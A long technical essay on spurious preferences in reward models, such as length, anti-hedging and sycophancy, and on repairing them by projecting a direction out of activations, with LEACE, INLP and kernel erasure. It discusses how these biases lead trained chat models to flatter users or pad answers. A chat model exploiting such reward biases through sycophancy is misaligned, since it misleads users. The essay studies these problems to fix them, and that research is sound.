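# When removing a single direction fixes a reward model's bias, and when it does not

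## Reward models, spurious preferences and what it means to remove a direction

A reward model is a language model adapted to give a response to a prompt a single numerical score. The score predicts how much a person would like the response, and developers use it to train chat models and to choose among candidate outputs. Reward models tend to respond to surface features as well as to quality. Length, confident wording, agreement with the user and a familiar style can all change the score without making the response better. Such a change is a spurious preference, or bias for short.

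One simple way to repair a biased reward model is to find a direction in its internal activations that tracks the unwanted feature, and subtract it before the model computes the score. This leaves the model's weights unchanged. It works well for some biases and badly for others, and it can fail for quite different reasons.

### From comparisons to a score

Developers have no formula for a good answer, so they estimate one from comparisons. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, often on a graded scale that developers then reduce to a binary choice. Lambert points out in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is often correct only relative to the rejected one. A pair may go into the training data even if both responses are wrong.

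The usual way to turn these choices into a score is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that an annotator prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ is then

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x, y^+)}{\exp r(x, y^+) + \exp r(x, y^-)}.$$

The predicted probability that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring response depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of one point about 73%, and a gap of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the weights to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

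*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report on a family of reasoning models, describes a typical reward model. Its developers started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a chat model with 72 billion parameters, and added a linear predictor, called the reward head, on top of its last hidden layer. They then trained the combined model for one pass over the preference data. The reward head multiplies each number in the last hidden layer's output vector by a learned weight and adds up the products, so anything that affects the score has to pass through that vector.

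### How the score shapes a chat model

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, which samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If the responses are about equally good, a spurious feature determines which one is kept, and a larger N provides more extreme examples of that feature to choose from.

In reinforcement learning the chat model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With that penalty the best attainable model has a known form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, take as their starting point:

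$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the starting model, but the reward model gives one of them an extra point for its length. With $\beta = 0.5$, the longer response ends up $e^2$ (about seven) times as likely as the shorter one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but the exponential explains how a modest bias in the score can become a strong bias in the chat model's responses.

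### Why features that merely accompany quality earn reward

Some of a reward model's biases come from its annotators. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that annotators may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Lambert likewise attributes sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement with the user, to human weaknesses that labelling instructions seldom cover. In these cases the reward model has correctly learned a flawed preference.

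A reward model can also reward a feature that no annotator cares about. Suppose the longer response wins 65% of comparisons, only because annotators prefer thorough answers and those tend to be longer. A reward model with no other information would fit the data best by adding ln(0.65/0.35), about 0.62 points, to the longer response. As the model gets better at detecting thoroughness, the length bonus becomes less useful, but nothing in training pushes it to zero while length still helps predict some of the choices. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes the general pattern as rewarding attributes that predict the labels without tracking quality, and cites length and sycophancy as documented examples.

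More data of the same kind would not show which features are spurious. Lamparth and colleagues stress that many different reward functions explain the same set of comparisons, however large, so a spurious feature can look exactly like a relevant one. They call a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all other features are fixed. Testing this directly requires the true reward, which nobody has for open-ended questions. Much of the experimental work therefore uses questions with checkable answers, where an experimenter can pad a correct solution and know that it is still correct.

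Outsiders also have little chance of tracing a bias to its source because, as Lambert notes, no open model as of 2026 comes with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. This makes a repair that needs only the finished model appealing.

### Activations and directions

As a network processes text, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). In a large model, the activation has thousands of entries, which makes it a point in a space with thousands of axes. A direction is a unit vector in that space, and it need not line up with any axis. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares directions to sliders, where each direction corresponds to some feature of the input and the position along it gives the feature's strength.

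The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that features correspond to directions in a model's activation space. If it holds for a given feature, the direction is easy to find by taking the average activation of examples that have the feature, subtracting the average of examples that lack it, and scaling the result to length one. This is called the difference-of-means direction. Null-space projection then sets the activation's component along that direction to zero for every input.

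*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives several decent reasons to expect the hypothesis to hold at least some of the time. Networks consist largely of operations that mix, scale and shift vectors, and features that lie along directions survive these with little distortion. Networks also rescale their activations repeatedly, which may favour storing information in a vector's direction rather than its length. Finally, researchers have found single directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and have changed the corresponding behaviour by intervening along them. The paper nonetheless describes the strong claim, that all features are neat linear directions, as almost certainly false for current transformer models.

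Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, collect exceptions in which language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral. These cases don't contradict the weaker claim that some features are directions, but no such case could, because the claim doesn't specify which features are directions. Lee and colleagues argue that a testable claim has to name the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset.

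One of their examples, a small network trained on records of the board game Othello, shows how much the choice of feature matters. Linear classifiers trained to predict from its activations whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, while classifiers for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99%. The activations did encode the board linearly, but in terms of whose stone was on each square, which the researchers had not tried first.

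*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings. That seems right here, and it means that good results elsewhere do not automatically transfer to reward models. Lee and colleagues report that, in experiments, linear structure is clearest in the middle layers of language models, while the nonlinear exceptions come most often from the last layer, where a reward head takes its input.

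### Four outcomes of projecting out a direction

Whether the repair works depends on how the model encodes the feature and on whether the score uses it. Four cases need separate names.

| Case | Can a linear classifier read the feature? | Does the score depend on it? | Effect of projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removable bias | Yes | Yes | The bias falls sharply; wanted behaviour survives |
| Entangled bias | Yes | Yes | The bias and a wanted signal fall together |
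| Nonlinearly encoded feature | No | Possibly | Little or none |
| Unused feature | Yes | No | The classifier fails; the scores stay put |

A classifier can detect a removable bias and an entangled one equally well, so high accuracy is a poor guide to whether removing the direction will fix the bias. A toy model illustrates the difference between the two. Its activation is two numbers, (x, y), and its reward head computes x + 2y.

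As an example of a removable bias, let x be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let y be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. A short correct answer, (1, 0), scores 1, while a long wrong answer, (0, 1), scores 2 and ranks higher. If the long and short examples are equally often correct, the difference-of-means direction is exactly the y axis. Projecting it out changes the scores to 1 and 0, so the correct answer ranks higher. If the long examples were correct more often, the direction would tilt towards x, and projecting it out would also remove some of the correctness signal.

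For an entangled bias, let y be 1 when the answer agrees with the user. Suppose the question is hard and the activations hold no independent sign of correctness, so x is 0 for every answer. The agreeing answer then scores 2 and its rival 0. This is harmful when the user is wrong (regressive agreement), but it ranks the better answer higher when the user is right (progressive agreement). Projecting out y gives both answers a score of 0 in either case, which removes the helpful agreement along with the harmful agreement because y represents both.

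Removing a direction fails for a different reason when the feature is encoded nonlinearly. Suppose responses with the feature sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and responses without it at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average to (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and gives no direction to remove. No straight line separates the groups, but the product of the two coordinates is 1 for responses with the feature and −1 for those without it. If these points are activations at an early layer, later layers can compute something like that product, and the score can then depend heavily on the feature. At the last layer, the head only takes a weighted sum, so it gives both groups the same average score, and the feature can matter only by raising scores in some contexts and lowering them in others. A feature can also be partly linear, in which case projection removes only the linear part.

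In a final variation, the reward head computes x alone, and y records whether a response uses British or American spelling. A classifier reads the spelling perfectly from y, but deleting y changes no score. To infer from the classifier that the reward head uses the spelling is to confuse forming a representation with using it, as Lee and colleagues describe. A classifier can only show that the model has formed one. Showing that a feature has become unreadable therefore does not establish any effect on the bias.

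### Tractable and resistant biases

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to sort real biases into tractable and resistant ones. They measured biases in five reward models and tried difference-of-means projection on the last layer's activation, just before the reward head. They class biases towards length, against hedging (wording that expresses uncertainty) and towards particular answer positions as tractable. They class sycophancy and sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models as resistant.

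Fein and colleagues present this division as a description of which biases respond to a linear first-order fix. They do not claim that the tractable biases are strictly linear in a geometric sense. They also observe that smaller or differently trained reward models can spread one bias over several directions, so a bias may be tractable in one model and only partly tractable in another.

The division is useful in practice, but "resistant" covers at least two of the cases above. Fein and colleagues attribute the failure on user agreement to its lying along the same line as useful signals, which would make it an entangled bias. They attribute style sensitivity to multiple nonlinear sources that vary with the prompt, which is closer to nonlinear encoding. For user agreement, they projected out a direction and saw the trade-off in the scores. For style, they report correlations and classifier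 results but no scores after a projection, so its place in the resistant group is more of a conjecture. The type of bias affects what to try next, because a more flexible eraser might remove a nonlinearly encoded feature, but erasing an entangled one more thoroughly would only do more damage to the wanted signal.

Someone with a biased reward model therefore has to decide whether to project out a direction, and then how to tell whether it worked. The score should stop changing with the feature when quality is fixed, and should still respond to the features it scored correctly before. Even if it passes both tests, the repair may only shift later training toward another bias, so testing on a fixed set of responses is not enough to show that it worked.

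## How a concept is erased with a linear projection

Null-space projection requires little computation beyond two averages and a subtraction. There is an exact condition for when linear classifiers can no longer detect a feature, and for a reward model with a linear head, one line of algebra gives the projection's effect on every score.

### From contrast pairs to an edited activation

The procedure starts with contrast pairs, which are two versions of a response that differ in the unwanted feature and as little else as possible. For hedging, Fein and colleagues paired "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…", keeping the question and answer the same. They took 500 examples from each of three question sets and 1,172 from a fourth. For each response, they recorded the last layer's activation at the final token.

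Write $\mu_+$ for the average activation of the responses with the feature and $\mu_-$ for the average of those without it. The difference-of-means direction is

$$p = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}.$$

The difference between the two averages equals the average difference within pairs, so anything both members of a pair share, such as the topic of the question, cancels out. Other properties that change with the feature, such as the number of intermediate steps in longer answers, still change the direction of $p$.

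The edit itself is

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

The dot product $p \cdot h$ measures how far the activation $h$ lies along $p$, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that component to subtract. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the component, 0.5 leaves half of it, and 1.5 halves its size and reverses its sign. Fein and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ except in their experiment on stated confidence, where they compared several strengths.

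The directions for length and hedging usually overlap, so removing both by subtracting the activation's original component along each one removes the overlap twice. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (1, 0). Subtracting the component along (1, 0) leaves (0, 0). Subtracting the original component along (0.6, 0.8) too gives (−0.36, −0.48), which is negative along both directions. Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation avoids this by subtracting from (0.6, 0.8) its own component along (1, 0) and rescaling the remainder to (0, 1). Subtracting the activation's components along (1, 0) and (0, 1) then removes everything in the plane of the two features exactly once.

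### Why equal means are enough

With $\alpha = 1$, the projection gives both groups of responses the same average activation, because the two averages differed only along $p$. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that linear erasure requires only that these averages be equal.

Let $X$ be the activation and $Z$ the label, with $k$ classes that all have positive probability. A linear predictor computes $b + WX$, and a loss function measures how badly the result fits the label. The labels are linearly guarded if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. Convex losses include squared error and the log loss that logistic regression minimises. Three conditions are then equivalent:

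1. The labels are linearly guarded.
2. Every class has the same mean activation.
3. Every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with every class label.

If the class means are equal, guardedness follows because no linear predictor can have a lower expected convex loss than the best constant predictor. A linear predictor's average prediction for class $i$ is $b + W\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i]$, which equals $b + W\,\mathbb{E}[X]$ for every class when the means are equal. By Jensen's inequality, the predictor's average loss over a class is at least the loss at its average prediction for that class. Its expected loss is therefore at least that of always predicting the constant $b + W\,\mathbb{E}[X]$, which is at least that of the best constant predictor.

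For the converse, log loss is enough. The best constant prediction gives each class its overall frequency $\pi_i$. If no linear predictor does better, moving the weights slightly away from zero cannot lower the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights must be zero at that point. For class $i$ the derivative is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\pi_i - \mathbf{1}[Z=i])\,X\big] = \pi_i\big(\mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i]\big).$$

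Since $\pi_i$ is positive, this is zero only if the mean of class $i$ equals the overall mean. Reversing the sign of the expression gives the covariance between $X$ and the indicator of class $i$, so the covariance is zero exactly when the two means are equal.

The theorem is about loss, so a linear classifier can still be more accurate than chance after the class means are made equal. Suppose a one-dimensional activation takes the values −1, −1 and 2 in one class and 1, 1 and −2 in the other. Both means are 0, so logistic regression achieves no lower loss than a constant prediction. Yet the rule "positive values belong to the second class" is right in four cases out of six. Nonlinear classifiers may recover more. The guarantee also covers only the data on which the means are equal. Removing a direction computed from 500 pairs equalises the class means on those pairs, but on new prompts it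 does so only to the extent that the pairs represent them.

Belrose and colleagues also prove that the class means are equal exactly when every linear function of the activation has the same average output for every class. So after linear erasure, any linear reward head gives the same average score to responses with the feature and responses without it.

### How many directions a feature needs

Every edit so far has been affine: it replaces $x$ with $Px + b$ for some matrix $P$ and vector $b$. Let $\Sigma_{XZ}$ be the matrix of covariances between activation and labels, with one column per class. The edit turns this matrix into $P\Sigma_{XZ}$, so it achieves linear erasure exactly when $P$ sends every column to zero. The column for class $i$ is $\pi_i(\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i] - \mathbb{E}[X])$. The columns sum to zero because the class means, weighted by $\pi_i$, average to the overall mean,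 so at most $k-1$ columns are linearly independent. Erasing a feature with $k$ classes therefore requires removing at most $k-1$ directions, and erasing a two-class feature requires removing only one, the difference of means.

An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), often removes far more. It trains a linear classifier to detect the feature, projects out the classifier's direction, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats. It removes more because a classifier's direction is generally not the difference of means. A good classifier also uses coordinates that carry no information about the feature, if they help cancel noise in the coordinates that do.

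A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Take two equally common classes with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so that the mean difference is (2, 0), and let the total covariance matrix be

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The least-squares classifier's direction is $\Sigma^{-1}$ times the mean difference, which is proportional to (2, −1). The second coordinate has a negative weight because it shares noise with the first. INLP projects out (2, −1), which leaves only the direction (1, 2). Along that direction the class means still differ by $2/\sqrt5$, about 0.89, so a new classifier can still predict the feature. The second round removes this direction too, leaving nothing of the activation. Projecting out the mean difference would have erased the feature in one step and kept the whole second coordinate.

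Belrose and colleagues found the same problem when they erased 18 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, from BERT, an early language model. Their own method, LEACE, removed 17 dimensions from a layer. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, yet a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. The choice of method also changed which layer seemed to depend most on parts of speech. When they erased the tags at one layer at a time and measured the damage to word prediction, INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. Because INLP removed hundreds of dimensions, the damage it did at layer 6 may have had little to do with parts of speech.

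A large number of INLP rounds is therefore weak evidence that a model spreads a feature over many directions. This matters for reward models because Fein and colleagues used INLP to check their division of biases into simple and complex. For a two-class feature, removing the mean difference removes all linear information about the feature from the data used to compute it. However, the direction of the mean difference can vary between kinds of prompt.

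### LEACE and the smallest sufficient edit

Many affine edits achieve linear erasure, including the one that replaces every activation with zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance. It subtracts the mean activation and then whitens the data, which means rescaling and mixing the coordinates until they are uncorrelated and all have variance one. In the whitened space it finds each activation's component along the directions that correlate with the label. It undoes the whitening on that component and subtracts the result from the original activation. In symbols,

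$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}} W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]),$$

where $W = (\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}$ is the whitening matrix, $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, and $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse when one exists.

For two classes with mean difference $\delta$ and an invertible covariance matrix, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mathbb{E}[X])}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta.$$

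LEACE moves each activation along the mean difference $\delta$, as null-space projection does. How far it moves each activation depends on $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, the least-squares classifier's direction. Applying the edit twice has the same effect as applying it once, so its matrix is a projection. The projection is oblique, meaning that it does not move points at right angles to the subspace where they land.

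In the example above, the orthogonal projection sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(0, x_2)$, at a mean squared cost equal to the variance of $x_1$, which is 2. LEACE sends it to $(x_2/2, x_2)$. The second coordinate has zero covariance with the label, so LEACE can use it freely, and the best linear guess of $x_1$ from $x_2$ is the covariance over the variance times $x_2$, or $x_2/2$. The cost is the error of that guess, $2 - 1 + 0.5 = 1.5$. If a reward head computes $x_1 + x_2$, the edits have these effects:

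| | No edit | Orthogonal projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | $(x_1, x_2)$ | $(0, x_2)$ | $(x_2/2, x_2)$ |
| Mean squared change | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Score | $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_2$ | $1.5\,x_2$ |
| Variance of the score | 6 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Mean score gap between classes | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Both edits close the gap, and LEACE keeps more of the spread in the scores. In two dimensions, the edited scores differ only by a constant factor, here 1.5, so best-of-N selection would choose the same response under either edit. With three or more dimensions, the two edits can rank responses differently.

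The difference between LEACE and an orthogonal method can be large, at least for heavy edits. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of seven language models and measured how well the models still predicted text. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with the orthogonal method. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The ordering was the same in all seven models. Removing one direction at one layer is a much smaller edit, so these results probably overstate what a reward model would gain from LEACE.

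LEACE uses an oblique projection, which can lengthen a vector, whereas an orthogonal projection never does. In the example, (0, 1) becomes (0.5, 1). When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer, activations in some models grew until the outputs were no longer valid numbers. They fixed this by blending LEACE with the orthogonal projection whenever LEACE alone would have increased the total variance. LEACE also needs the full covariance matrix, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for an activation of 4,096 numbers. A few hundred contrast pairs are enough to estimate a usable difference of means, but not to estimate this matrix well.

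### When ordinary steering is already optimal

People who steer chat models use the same subtraction, usually without asking whether it is the best one. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that it coincides with LEACE if the activations are already white (zero mean and identity covariance).

Real activations are not white, but when a single direction is removed, the two edits can agree without whiteness. They differ by only a constant shift whenever $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is parallel to $\delta$. This holds when an activation's position along the mean difference is uncorrelated with its position in every perpendicular direction. In the worked example, the edits differ only because the coordinates have a covariance of 1. The constant shift doesn't matter for a linear reward head, because it changes every score by the same amount.

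Gaintseva and colleagues also extend the method from erasing a concept to replacing it with another. Doubling the subtraction ($\alpha = 2$) turns erasure into a reflection, which swaps a concept with its absence. Their own method, MidSteer, changes the activations so that their covariance with one concept matches the covariance they originally had with a target concept. It reduces to LEACE when the target is constant. They estimated these quantities from 1,000 samples for the concepts and 50,000 for the covariance matrix.

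One of their experiments steered Llama-2-7B-chat to be less toxic, with and without the covariance correction, and had a judge model rate from 0 to 10 how well unrelated concepts were preserved. At five times the strength of erasure, ordinary steering raised toxicity slightly, from 0.371 to 0.380, and cut the rating for unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11. Steering with the correction lowered toxicity to 0.346 and kept the rating at 8.47. At three times the strength of erasure, both versions preserved unrelated concepts about equally well. The correction seems to matter most when steering goes far beyond erasure, which repairing a reward model doesn't require.

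### What projection does to a linear reward head

Suppose the reward head computes $w \cdot h$, plus perhaps a constant. After the projection, the score is

$$w \cdot h' = w \cdot h - \alpha (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p) = \big(w - \alpha (w \cdot p)\,p\big) \cdot h.$$

So editing the activation just before a linear head has the same effect as editing the head instead. A developer can compute the new weights once and store them, so the repaired model runs as fast as before. In the worked example, where $w$ is (1, 1), the projection changes the head to (0, 1) and LEACE changes it to (0, 1.5).

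If $w \cdot p = 0$, the projection changes no scores. The average bias on the contrast pairs is $w \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, which is $w \cdot p$ times the length of the mean difference. The projection therefore has no effect exactly when this average bias is zero. Otherwise, setting $\alpha = 1$ removes all of the average bias on those pairs.

This is a strong result, and it limits what can go wrong at the last layer. One possibility is entanglement. Let $\delta_q$ be the mean difference for a wanted feature such as correctness. The projection lowers the average reward for that feature by

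$$\alpha\,(w \cdot p)(p \cdot \delta_q).$$

The loss depends on how heavily the head weights $p$ and on how far the wanted feature lies along $p$. If the wanted feature is perpendicular to $p$, its average reward stays the same. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) uses LEACE to measure a related kind of overlap, by erasing one concept and calculating what fraction of another concept's readability disappears with it. If erasing agreement removed a high fraction of correctness's readability, that would be a warning, although it would not show whether the reward head uses either concept.

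The bias may instead vary between contexts. Suppose that hedging adds (1, 1) to the activation for half of all prompts and (1, −1) for the rest, and that the head is again (1, 1). Hedging then changes the score by 2 for half the prompts and by 0 for the others, an average of 1. The mean difference is (1, 0), and projecting it out leaves the head (0, 1). Hedging now changes the score by +1 for half the prompts and −1 for the others. The average bias is now zero, but its average size, ignoring sign, is still 1. Best-of-N selection compares responses to one prompt at a time, so it would still favor hedged responses on some prompts and unhedged ones on others. This is also why a direction can fail on a new kind of prompt.

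A linear head cannot read out a bias nonlinearly, so any bias left after the projection has to come from directions other than $p$ and average out to zero over the pairs. This argument holds only at the last layer, because an edit made earlier still has nonlinear layers after it.

### Which reward models have a linear head

Not all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested clearly fit this description. Two are Llama models, and the standard classification version of Llama has a linear layer on top, according to documentation quoted in the forum thread *How does Llama For Sequence Classification determine what class corresponds to what label?* The two Qwen models probably share this design.

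DeBERTa, an older model, does not apply its final linear layer directly to the last hidden layer. The code in Microsoft's *Source code for DeBERTa.deberta.pooling* (2019) takes the last layer's activation at the first token, multiplies it by a weight matrix, and applies GELU, a smooth nonlinear function. Hugging Face's *DeBERTa-v2* documentation places the linear layer on top of this pooled vector. Equal class means in the last hidden layer therefore do not guarantee equal average scores. Projecting a direction out of the pooled vector would restore the guarantee.

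Fein and colleagues describe using the activation at the last token, but DeBERTa's standard head uses only the first. Editing the last token after the final layer would therefore leave DeBERTa's score unchanged, yet their projections changed its scores substantially, so either the edit or the head must have differed from these descriptions. DeBERTa's results are still informative about what the repair achieved, but they are not a clean test of the algebra for a linear head.

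### An early test on biographies

In their 2023 paper, Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on a different kind of bias, in a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies. BERT turned each biography into a vector, and LEACE erased gender from the vector. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

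The measure of bias was the gap between women and men in true-positive rate, the share of people in a profession whom the classifier correctly assigned to it. The typical gap across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The theorem does not imply that the gap should fall to zero, because linear erasure equalises the average output for women and men overall, and differences can remain within each profession.

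Refitting the profession classifier to the edited vectors brought accuracy back up slightly, to 78.1%, but it also raised the gap to 0.158, most of the way back to its original value. A linear classifier still could not predict gender from the vectors, because refitting had not changed them. A reward head retrained after a projection could behave the same way. No linear head can restore an average gap on data where the class means are equal, but a retrained head can put more weight on directions along which the feature raises scores in some contexts and lowers them in others.

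## What a classifier can still recover after linear erasure

Linear erasure gives every class the same mean activation but may leave other differences between the classes. A nonlinear classifier can still recover the label if the classes differ in how widely their activations spread or in how their coordinates vary together.

In the earlier example of a nonlinearly encoded feature, four equally common clusters lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) with the feature, and at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) without it. Both class means are (0, 0), so LEACE leaves every activation unchanged, and a classifier can still recover the label without error from the sign of $x_1x_2$. Even a linear rule can be fairly accurate, because equal class means limit how much a linear predictor can reduce its loss, but don't limit its accuracy in the same way. For example, guessing that the feature is present only when $x_1 + x_2 > 1$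 is right for three of the four clusters.

Unequal variances have a similar effect. Suppose the two classes are equally common and the activation is a single number, normally distributed around zero in both, with a standard deviation of 3 when the feature is present and 1 when it is absent. No linear predictor has a lower loss than a constant. Yet a classifier that guesses "present" when the number is more than 1.57 from zero, and "absent" otherwise, is right about 74% of the time.

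A difference in spread can also bias selection. In the four-cluster example, a reward head that computes $x_1 + x_2$ gives responses with the feature a score of 2 or −2, and all other responses 0. Both groups average 0, but only responses with the feature can get the top score. If responses are sampled equally often from the four clusters, best-of-4 selection keeps a response with the feature 69% of the time, and best-of-16 does so 99% of the time.

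### Why the choice of layer matters

After an edit in a middle layer, later layers can turn the remaining information back into a difference in means. Suppose the next layer has two units that compute $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and $\max(0, -x_1 - x_2)$. They map the two clusters with the feature to (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the other two clusters to (0, 0). The class means are now (1, 1) and (0, 0), so a linear head after this layer can reward the feature.

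The later layers of a finished model do not adapt to the edit, so they can rebuild a feature only through computations they already perform. Whether they do has to be checked in each model. In a transformer, attention can also restore the feature by copying information from other tokens. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) places its edits to a language model after the final layer, because later attention to unedited tokens partly undoes an earlier edit.

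Erasing a feature at one layer changes the activations at every later layer, so erasers fitted to the unedited model may miss part of the feature when applied at several layers. Belrose and colleagues therefore fitted the erasers in order from the first layer, each to activations that the earlier erasers had changed. They leave open whether a model trained under such edits would learn to store the feature in a purely nonlinear form.

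### How a classifier with linear scores can leak the feature

It seems safe to put a linear classifier on top of linearly erased activations. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, showed that this depends on how many labels the classifier has. A log-linear classifier computes a linear score for each label and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, as logistic regression does. Take a family of such classifiers and find the lowest log loss that any of them can reach when predicting a concept, first without the activations and then with them. The drop in loss is the information about the concept that the family can extract from the activations. The activations guard the concept to within $\varepsilon$ if this drop is below $\varepsilon$.

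A classifier trained for another task on the guarded activations processes them further. This processing can increase the information about the concept that the family can extract, because it may compute functions that no member of the family can compute alone. It can never increase ordinary mutual information with the concept.

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that with two task labels and a two-valued concept, the predicted label leaks less than $\varepsilon$ about the concept. Their proof assumes classifiers whose output probabilities are rounded to two values, $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Equal class means do not guarantee guardedness against these classifiers. In the four-cluster example, the rule $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ with rounded probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 has a log loss of 0.81 bits, compared with 1 bit for always predicting 0.5. The feature is always present when $x_1 + x_2 > 1$.

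A related result uses accuracy instead of loss, and is easier to apply to a reward model that accepts responses above a threshold. If half the responses have the feature and no linear classifier can detect it with more than 52% accuracy, the acceptance rates with and without the feature differ by at most four percentage points. A developer should therefore measure a linear classifier's accuracy after erasure as well as its loss.

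With more than two labels, the protection can fail completely. If a four-label classifier's weight vectors point towards the four clusters, its highest-scoring label identifies the cluster, and the cluster determines whether the feature is present. This works because choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step, even though each score is linear. Ravfogel and colleagues generalised this to any data in which flat boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of the concept. For such data, some multi-label classifier reveals almost the whole concept, however well it is guarded in the activations.

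They tested this on the biographies dataset from the LEACE experiments, using an older linear eraser. Profession classifiers with two labels leaked little about gender. When they trained the classifiers to leak gender, 4 to 8 labels were enough to recover it almost perfectly. This shows that a classifier can leak gender after erasure, but not that an ordinary profession classifier does. A reward model with a single score has no set of labels, but a chat model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands. Linear erasure just before that choice does not guarantee that the chosen tokens are independent of the feature.

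### Kernels protect only against themselves

An eraser can also work in a space that includes nonlinear combinations of the coordinates. A kernel is a similarity function that equals a dot product in such a space. For a quadratic kernel on two coordinates, the space includes $x_1x_2$, so the four-cluster feature becomes a direction that an eraser can remove.

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to erase gender from GloVe, an older set of word vectors. They erased it in the kernel's space and trained a small network to make the corresponding edit to the original vectors. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. Afterwards, a classifier using the same polynomial kernel as the eraser averaged 59%. A polynomial classifier with different settings still reached 98%, and a neural network with one hidden layer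 reached 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used.

Changing a kernel or its settings changes the nonlinear features, and the eraser had removed only those that made gender readable in one space. It also didn't fully protect against some matching classifiers, which reached 69% with a Gaussian kernel and 75% with a Laplace kernel. Some of the failure may therefore come from the approximations, including the network that translated the edit back. Either way, a low score from the classifier an eraser was designed to defeat is weak evidence that other classifiers will score low too.

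### The case for intractability

*LEACE* conjectures that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, there is no tractable way to edit activations that hides a concept from every nonlinear classifier and preserves other information. The edit must preserve other information because setting every activation to zero would hide every concept.

Erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as extracting it. In the worst case, the activations could contain the label in encrypted form, and an eraser that cannot find the label cannot selectively remove it. If a known algorithm generated the data, one could instead break the link between the label and the activations at its source.

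Encryption is an extreme case, and a linear reward head that could not decrypt the label could not use it either. The worry is more serious for a middle layer, because later layers might be able to decrypt the label. The conjecture is still unproved, but the kernel results fit it well. Two methods from 2026 have since come much closer to nonlinear erasure in practice.

### Obliviator and the price of erasure

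Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It sums squared covariances between nonlinear functions of two variables and, with suitable kernels, is zero only if the variables are independent. For $n$ examples the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH),$$

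where $K$ contains the similarities between representations, $L$ those between labels, and $H$ subtracts the averages. In the four-cluster example the ordinary covariance with the label is zero, but HSIC is positive because $x_1x_2$ varies with the label.

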